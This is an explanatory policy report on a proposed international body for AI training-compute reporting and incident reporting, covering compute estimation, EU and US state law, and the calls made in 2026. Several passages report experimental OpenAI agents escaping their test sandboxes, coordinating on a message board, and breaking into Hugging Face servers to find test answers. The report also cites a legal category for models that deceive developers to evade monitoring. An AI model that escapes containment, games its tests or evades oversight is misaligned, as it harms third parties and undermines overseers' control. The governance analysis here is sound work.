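# Designing an international body for reporting AI training compute and incidents

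## What an international reporting body for AI would do

An international reporting body for artificial intelligence (AI) would collect figures on how much computing power companies use to train their most capable models, along with reports of harm caused by AI systems. It would share both among governments. No such body exists as of early December 2026. Governments, scientists and AI companies called in 2026 for an international institution for advanced AI, but they have different institutions in mind, and only some of them want one that gathers data.

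Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next. A general-purpose model can do tasks it was not specifically built for, such as writing software or answering legal questions. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models. They increasingly sell these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with access to other software.

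Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a developer runs the model on enormous quantities of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Regulators care about the total because more training compute has generally produced more capable models. The total is also useful because a developer must plan and pay for the computation before the model exists, so a figure is available earlier than any test result.

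An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, though the exact definition varies by law. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that makes machine-learning tools, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. The OpenAI case would have been a near miss if the agents had broken out but been unable to get into any outside server.

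### Five jobs

Proposals for an international AI agency often run together five jobs that other fields have tended to give to different institutions:

- Collecting data means gathering figures in a common format and passing them on. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative does this for oil and gas, with monthly statistics that governments supply.
- Assessing science means reading the existing research and stating what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does.
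- Setting standards means writing down what good practice is. The International Civil Aviation Organization does so for air travel.
- Inspecting means checking on the spot whether a declaration is true. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material.
- Coordinating a response means getting many governments to act together in an emergency. The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency and recommend measures.

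Some bodies do more than one of these jobs (the IAEA also writes safety standards, and the World Health Organization collects a great deal of data), but the division matters for design because the jobs need different powers. Inspectors need a legal right of entry. A standards body needs its members to agree on good practice, which is hard in a field that changes every few months. A data body can start with an agreed form and some reason for people to fill it in truthfully.

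*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate the functions such a body could perform. It lists eight, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance, and groups them into four model institutions. Data collection is not one of the eight. Monitoring compute falls under "control AI inputs", where the existing example is export controls on semiconductors. This is an awkward fit, because a government might be willing to report how much compute its companies use and still refuse to let anyone limit the amount.

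By contrast, institutions for assessing AI already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it endorses no policy. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, and UN News (2025) described a plan for it to report each year to a Global Dialogue of governments. Both can assess only what somebody has disclosed, so their reviews will not reveal an incident or a training run that a company keeps to itself.

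### The Global AI Observatory

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, set out the fullest early plan for a data body. The six authors came from University College London, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several research non-profits, and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs published the plan in July 2023. They started from the thought that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. They did not offer the observatory as a substitute for regulation. They called it a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. It would have six functions:

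1. a global incident database in a standard format, which would record each system's purpose and use and some details of its training and evaluation;
2. a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, judged by the number of people affected, the hours they spend with the system and the stakes, ideally with rules on outside access to the models;
3. a shared collection of basic facts about AI, such as spending, geography, fields and uses;
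4. working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as labour markets, education, media and health care;
5. options for regulation, including model laws that countries could adapt;
6. an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions about technologies two to three years away.

The database, the registry and the collection of facts are data work. The working groups and the annual report are assessment, and the model laws come close to standard-setting, although the plan leaves prescription to governments. It includes no inspections or emergency management. The body would be modelled on the IPCC but work much faster, with quick assessments of new developments and contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. Governments, scientific bodies and universities would all be members. The plan also suggests rewards for whistleblowers, similar to those in US government schemes.

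The observatory proposal does not mention training compute. Its registry would select systems by their reach, so it would list them only after release, once many people use them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably not have been listed, since they were experimental and had no public users. A register of training compute would be more likely to include such a model, because it would record the model when it was trained. The observatory is therefore a good template for reporting incidents but offers little for reporting compute.

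### The calls of 2026

The first of the year's prominent requests came from OpenAI. On 8 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of the organisation's goals, they wrote, should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not ask for incident reports or compute figures, or say how anyone would know when slowing was needed.

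Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that a week before the post, OpenAI's chief rival, Anthropic, had said a slowdown would probably be a good thing if it were possible, and that both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Altman made a narrower proposal in a July op-ed, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give access to the technology to nations and companies that follow the rules. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In these months the industry asked for standards and ways to slow development, and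 more or less assumed that the monitoring and reporting they depend on would exist.

Governments took up incident reporting on 21 September, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release. It asks governments and regional organisations for common standards and more transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A News reported that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

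The text makes governments and regional organisations responsible for incident reporting and does not give the new institution that task. Its thresholds are defined by capability, with no mention of compute or of who would do the measuring. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

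Scientists made the most definite request for reporting. In an open letter of 13 October, more than 400 of them, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to standardise ways of containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment meant to confine it. Developers would have to report these failures, and the reports would eventually become public. Until better containment methods exist, the signatories want models that can carry out cyberattacks cut off from outside networks by default. Because the register would cover only containment failures, it would include the Hugging Face breach but not, for example, a fraud committed with an ordinary chatbot. The signatories did not ask for compute data.

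Two more requests followed in November. On the 9th the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered leaders and AI executives, mostly by video, for the Paris Call for AI Security. Its signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported. The signatories, companies as well as governments, also agreed to a small form of data collection, putting the non-sensitive results of model evaluations into a common public repository. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

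On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking member states for a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent and credible oversight. He wanted it "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. His term ends in December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had told reporters before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, as Global Issues reported, and that countries could use it to build up their own safety institutions.

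Incident reporting was a modest part of what Guterres asked for. He said that greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In his address to the summit, he also called for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Any shared database would need these first. Participants in Bridgetown discussed compute as a resource to distribute rather than something to report, and proposed regional pools of processors for countries that have none.

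| Call | Incident reporting | Training compute data | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 June | Not requested | Not requested | An organisation to coordinate leading developers and slow them when needed |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | Shared reporting, through governments and regional organisations | Not requested | States to explore one for standards, verification and convening |
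| Scientists' letter, 13 October | Mandatory for containment failures, public in time | Not requested | A body for containment standards and incident records |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Pledge to strengthen early warning and notification | None reported | Signatories to study a cooperation mechanism |
| Guterres at Bridgetown, 23 November | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | None reported | A framework with independent oversight |

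The year's politics therefore give little support to the case for a body that collects compute data. The Finnish-Norwegian text is probably the best opening. If states are to convene when a model crosses a capability threshold, someone needs advance notice of it, and training compute is one of the few figures available before the model exists.

### The case for a reporting body

The basic argument has three premises:

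1. The risks of frontier AI cross borders.
2. No government sees enough of frontier AI on its own to judge those risks.
3. Governments and companies would decide differently if they had shared data.

If all of them hold, states have good reason to set up a common reporting body. None of them is beyond dispute.

The easiest claim to support is that the risks cross borders. Ho and colleagues point out that people use AI products across borders and that misuse and accidents also spread across them, so national rules may fail to protect even the country that makes them. Gill likewise said that the models come from a couple of places but the risk can travel anywhere. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

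The fact that AI can cause harm in any country is a stronger reason for sharing incident reports internationally than for making prevention international. If nearly all frontier models come from two countries, two national regulators could prevent most of the harm. The Hugging Face breach somewhat fits this view, since both companies are American. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, regards the recent breaches as mainly failures of engineering, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), and a developer's home authority can demand better engineering without help from other countries. But a country harmed by a foreign company's AI may need information from abroad. An interviewer in Bridgetown asked the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should pay if one of its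 agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes. Her government would first have to find out whose agent it was, and nothing obliges a regulator in another country to tell it.

Most governments plainly see too little of AI development on their own. Mulgan and colleagues describe figures scattered among national agencies, private firms and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with much of the most important work deliberately secret. The problem may be smaller for the governments that matter most. The United States has most of the leading developers within its reach, and according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, six large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House about a month before the scientists' letter. A government that already sees a good deal gains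 less from pooling information than its partners do. Without the United States and China, a reporting body would mostly collect information from states with little to report.

The American and Chinese governments cannot see inside each other's AI laboratories, though each would presumably like to. Nobody knows whether either would share its own figures to get the other's. Ho and colleagues count getting states to take part among the main difficulties for any international AI organisation that sets and monitors rules. Both countries are paying the subject some attention. The US Treasury Secretary took part in Macron's meeting, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts at Bridgetown.

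The case for a reporting body depends most on the premise that shared data would change decisions, which is also the premise with the least evidence. Supporters of this premise usually cite aviation. According to Arab48, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the scientists' letter, argued that the whole airline industry learns from the study of each accident. He added that countries can report together without adopting the same rules. If he is right, governments that disagree about regulation could still join.

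The record of international panels gives reason for doubt. Mulgan and colleagues, who proposed a new panel modelled on the IPCC, conceded that the UN had created many committees on digital technology, "generally with little effect". The IPCC itself has informed governments since 1988, but global emissions rose for most of that time. The scientists also concede, in the letter quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, that some of the year's breaches came from "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A laboratory that skips precautions it already knows about will not learn much from a register of similar lapses elsewhere.

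The signatories gave accountability as a second reason for their register, and this objection weakens that reason less. A company that expects its lapses to become public has a motive to prevent them, whether or not anyone learns from them. It also has a motive to hide them, so the threat of publicity works only if someone outside the company could notice a missing report.

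## Measuring and reporting training compute

A reporting body can compare training runs only if companies count compute in the same way. Developers can calculate compute from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the European Union's AI Act, allow either method.

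### Counting the operations

Counting from the model takes two numbers. Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that the model learns from. For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations. The formula leaves out the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another, but in a big model these are a small share of the total unless the passages are extremely long.

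Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of California's threshold of 10^26.

Counting from the hardware takes four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose the developer of the example model has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and gets 40% utilisation. The chips then do 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total, so they need six million seconds, or about 70 days, to reach 2.4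 × 10^25 operations.

The formula with the six overstates the training compute of a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. If the example model used only 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters on each token, its training compute would be 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The hardware method works for any design, but its result depends heavily on the utilisation figure. A developer that assumed 50% instead of 40% would report 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must also use the chip's peak speed at the precision used in training, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, so the total isn't adjusted for precision.

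The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way. In the example, the true figure would lie between 1.7 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even at the low end. But a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be above the threshold without knowing it.

The total is also a poor indicator of a model's size. In the Commission's worked examples, a small model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while another with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more compute because it was trained on eleven times as much text.

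### What the law already requires

The EU comes closest to collecting the training compute figures that a reporting body would want. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

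In practice, the notice may be due before training starts. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the figure for as long as they develop the model. The notice is short, giving the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describing how the developer arrived at it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also keep documents on the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

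The EU kept these rules when it revised the Act in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows the same threshold and two-week deadline. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The counting rules have less legal force than the threshold, because the guidelines do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

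The Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before then. Some internal uses count, such as relying on a model to provide a service to others. But if the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, the company may not have had to notify the Commission about it. An international compute register would cover experimental models only if its rules applied to training itself, regardless of what the developer plans to do with the model.

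California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law uses compute only to decide who has duties, and no developer has to file its compute figure. The main duties are writing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, and the heaviest fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

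Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and requires safety frameworks and incident reports rather than compute figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had one provision that California's law lacks, covering small models distilled from large ones. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law.

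President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report very large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how the government was also starting to require compute providers, the companies that own or rent out data centres, to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No general federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it, and the 2026 White House safety accord is voluntary. So the US government has no routine count of the compute used in leading American developers' training runs, while the European Commission is entitled to one for any model intended for Europe.

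### Hard cases

The formulas assume that a developer trains one model, once, on data that already exists. Developers now do much of their work after pretraining, the main training run, and they also use older models to help train new ones. A reporting body would have to decide which of this compute to include. The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed attempt so far.

In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and a grader scores the attempts so that training can strengthen whatever worked. Both the EU and California count it toward training compute. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with pretraining, and anything the developer does to the model later, even after release, adds to the same total. The formula of six operations per parameter per token does not fit here, because generating an attempt takes only about two. Suppose the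 example model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then learns from the best tenth of them. Generating the attempts takes 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and learning from them takes 1.2 × 10^24, raising the total from 2.4 × 10^25 to about 2.9 × 10^25. A developer need not include the compute for training a separate grading model.

**Synthetic data** is training text that an AI model has written. Developers must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discard. If they generate 100 samples and keep ten, they count all 100. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. This makes sense for a developer that finds such data online, but a company could also lower its own total by publishing a dataset before training on it.

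In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model. Suppose the example model generates 5 trillion tokens and a model with 20 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the private data takes 2 × 10^24, so the small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. Yet it may have picked up much of the ability of a model that took 2.4 × 10^25 to train. New York's 2025 bill covered a distilled model if its parent was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. For a register, asking the developer to name the parent model would be simpler. Analysts could then trace which models derive from which without agreeing on how much of the parent's compute to count toward the small model.

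When reporting training compute, developers may exclude failed experiments with synthetic data and research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the duty to count discarded samples, because a company that generates a large batch of text, finds it useless and starts again can plausibly call the batch a failed experiment. The research exemption depends on people drawing the lessons, so it is unclear how it would apply when AI agents run the experiments and use the results to improve the next model. Excluding experiments is still reasonable if the aim is to describe a model, but less reasonable if governments want to know how much compute a company is using to get ahead. For that, they would need a separate, company-wide figure.

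**Split runs.** A developer might divide the example run equally between three compute providers in different countries. Each would see 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although the total is well above it. The law still covers the run because the threshold applies to the model, and the developer can add up the parts. A developer that merges separately trained models must likewise count the training of each. But no single compute provider, and perhaps no single government, would see enough to notice if the developer left something out.

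Tracking compute is harder when the work passes from one company to another. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. In the example, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Three companies could each add 7 × 10^24 FLOP in turn, nearly doubling the total, and none would have to notify anyone. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and calls the rule forward-looking.

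### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Regulators treat training compute as a sign of capability, and capability as a sign of risk. The Commission uses compute mostly for practical reasons, since it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Heim and colleagues add that focusing on very large amounts of compute limits oversight to a small group of customers and spares everyone else the paperwork.

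The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. Compute can flag the wrong models, such as one that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only plays chess or forecasts the weather. The Commission has two ways of correcting errors. The developer of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most capable, though safeguards are not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also decide that a model below that threshold is capable or influential enough to count. It has been slow to develop this second power, and *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for such decisions.

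A more serious objection to a fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. A company that trains a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP now could match it in two years with 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, companies have been spending more on training, so more models cross the threshold each year. A fixed threshold therefore misses some dangerous models that were trained efficiently and includes many others that are no longer near the frontier.

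The EU is already facing the second of these problems. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the July amendments did not change it.

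Outsiders can't easily tell how far the largest runs of 2026 exceed these thresholds, because the leading developers generally keep their figures secret. The hardware formula gives a rough idea of what is possible. Fifty thousand chips like those in the example, at 40% utilisation, would do about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and Heim and colleagues were already describing data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips in 2024. The pace of efficiency gains is uncertain for much the same reason. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute went into models of comparable ability, and that figure is usually missing for the newest models, though a register could supply it.

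Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model afterwards. Models often do better on hard problems if they can work for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the number of agents did not affect the training compute of the model behind them. A second threshold, for the compute used to run models, might not have helped. If the example model powered 1,200 agents, each producing 100 tokens a second, they would need roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP a day. That is less than a five-thousandth of the model's training compute, and it could easily go unnoticed among ordinary customer traffic.

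These are good arguments against relying on compute alone to decide which models are dangerous. They are weaker against a reporting scheme, where a false alarm means an unnecessary form rather than a round of safety tests. Missing a dangerous model is just as bad in either case, though, so a register should also record test results once they exist. The register could also use a threshold that changes over time. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) suggests one high enough to exclude models already in use but low enough to include the next generation. An international body might, for example, set the threshold each year at a tenth of the largest training run reported the year before. This would stop the register from filling up with ordinary models, but it would miss more of the dangerous models trained with relatively little compute as the threshold rose. The body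 would therefore need some power to ask about particular models below the threshold.

### What compute providers can record

So far the figures have all come from developers, who have reasons to distort them. Heim and colleagues propose using compute providers as a second source. Banks already do something similar when they identify customers and keep records of payments for the authorities. A compute provider knows who is paying and has basic technical data on how its chips are running. Heim and colleagues argue that this information is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and to work out how much compute the job used.

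A provider cannot normally see what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. This limits the arrangement but also makes it easier for developers to accept. A provider would also be unable to see most of the hard cases above, because its records would show only a block of computation. Only the developer could explain how much of that computation went into the final model and how much into failed experiments.

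The larger difficulty is that several of the most important developers, including Google and Meta, get compute from their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with the companies that supply them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by claiming to have no customer. This would produce a record, but no independent party would have confirmed it. A reporting body would need another way to check it, such as comparing declared compute with the number of chips a company owns.

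### A specimen report

The form below combines the EU's early notice with some of the fields that McKernon and colleagues propose for national registries. They want developers to register models before public release and to review their entries twice a year. The form keeps the twice-yearly review but starts with a filing before training, so it also covers models that developers only use internally.

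A developer would file for any run expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP, at least at first, because companies that sell in Europe already have to make that calculation. A compute provider would have to report at a lower threshold, since it may host only part of a run. A reasonable starting point is 10^24 FLOP for one customer in one quarter. Annual reports from providers would be too infrequent, because the example run takes only 70 days.

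The entries describe the example model, with the run split equally between three providers and the reinforcement learning added later.

| Field | Specimen entry | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | Issued by the reporting body | Developer, who passes it to each compute provider | Before the run |
| Developer and responsible contact | Company name, country, named officer | Developer | Before the run |
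| Planned training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Before the run |
| Counting method and margin of error | From the model; within 30% | Developer | Before the run, revised afterwards |
| Where the run takes place | Three compute providers in three countries | Developer | Before the run, and whenever it changes |
| Parent models and private synthetic data | None | Developer | Before the run, and whenever it changes |
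| Chips supplied | 5.6 million chip-hours, with type of chip | Each compute provider | Every quarter |
| Type of work | Large-scale training | Each compute provider | Every quarter |
| Actual training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Within two weeks of the end of the run |
| Compute added since | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, reinforcement learning | Developer | Twice a year |
| Status and test results | Internal use only; results attached | Developer | Twice a year, and before release |
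| Compute for all research and experiments | One total for the company | Developer | Once a year |

The form omits the number of parameters and training tokens, although McKernon and colleagues would include both. Developers would have to keep those figures on file to support their estimate, but a reporting body can compare training runs without them, and a competitor could learn a good deal from them about how a developer builds its models.

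The run number lets the body identify a training run split across three providers. Each provider reports 5.6 million chip-hours under the same number, and the three entries add up to the 16.7 million that the developer's estimate implies at 40% utilisation. A provider that sees a large training job without a run number would still report it, and the body could then ask the customer why it had not filed.

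The Commission can already demand the planned compute and the counting method, at least for models intended for the European market. Requiring quarterly entries from compute providers would take new law almost everywhere, including in the United States, where the abandoned federal scheme covered only foreign customers. The annual research total would probably meet the most resistance, because it reveals more about a company's strategy than about any one model. It is also the only entry that would show a developer using large amounts of compute on experiments for a model it has not yet started to train.

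## Defining and reporting AI incidents

Training runs are fairly easy to tell apart, but people disagree about what counts as an AI incident. The most widely used definitions are those published in 2024 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's definition of an AI incident follows the general one given earlier, except that an incident can also be a series of events, and the AI system may cause the harm only indirectly. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Violations of human rights, and of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, also count. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

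A near miss is a hazard that came close to causing harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. If a nurse notices the error in time, it is a near miss. If an engineer finds the fault before the hospital installs the system, it is a hazard but not a near miss, because no patient came close to harm.

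In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. They cover the event and the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the data, model and task involved. A reporting body could adopt these criteria as they are, but the framework leaves each country to decide which events companies must report and how quickly.

How quickly an incident should be reported depends on who needs the report. An authority that wants to learn from incidents needs a detailed account and can usually wait days or weeks for it. Other companies need to hear about a shared weakness before it harms them, though they rarely need to know whose system failed first. Companies can sometimes give these warnings directly, without a regulator. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about flaws in a JFrog product that OpenAI's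 agents had exploited, and helped test the repairs, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Emergency services need to know about an incident within hours, but often need only a sentence or two. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents covers this kind of message between governments. A reporting body for AI could receive the detailed accounts and circulate warnings drawn from them, but in an emergency it would mostly help by having the right phone numbers ready.

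### What the laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". There are four categories:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, after a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control;
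3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to bring out that behaviour.

New York copied this definition into its RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it gives developers much less time to report. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

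The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", and its list of harms is close to the OECD's. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these developers, but the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. The Act separately requires incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be reported to national authorities.

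| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, as a category of their own | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
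| California SB 53 | The four categories of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority, if life is at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four categories | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
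| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same four categories | A state agency | Arnold and Llerena give no deadline |

An event can be reportable in the EU but not in the US, or the reverse. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the EU code would have five days to report it. None of the three US states would require a report, because a theft counts there only if it leads to death or bodily injury. California would require a report within 15 days if a model hid its activity from its developer's monitoring in a way that pointed to a much greater risk of catastrophe, even if the developer caught it before it did any harm. The EU's definition would not cover that event, because nothing had been harmed.

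Governments may take years to agree on a definition of an AI incident, so an international body could not resolve this simply by picking the best one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to the US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which Congress passed in 2022 and which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. It would be more practical to accept reports under any national definition and record which one applied. California and New York already do something similar on a small scale, since both can let a developer meet their rules by reporting under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

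### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The most active was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the agents' usual safeguards for the test, but they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many got around these limits, began leaving messages for one another on a message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. They ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, so the often-quoted figure of 1,200 overstates the number that took part in the break-in.

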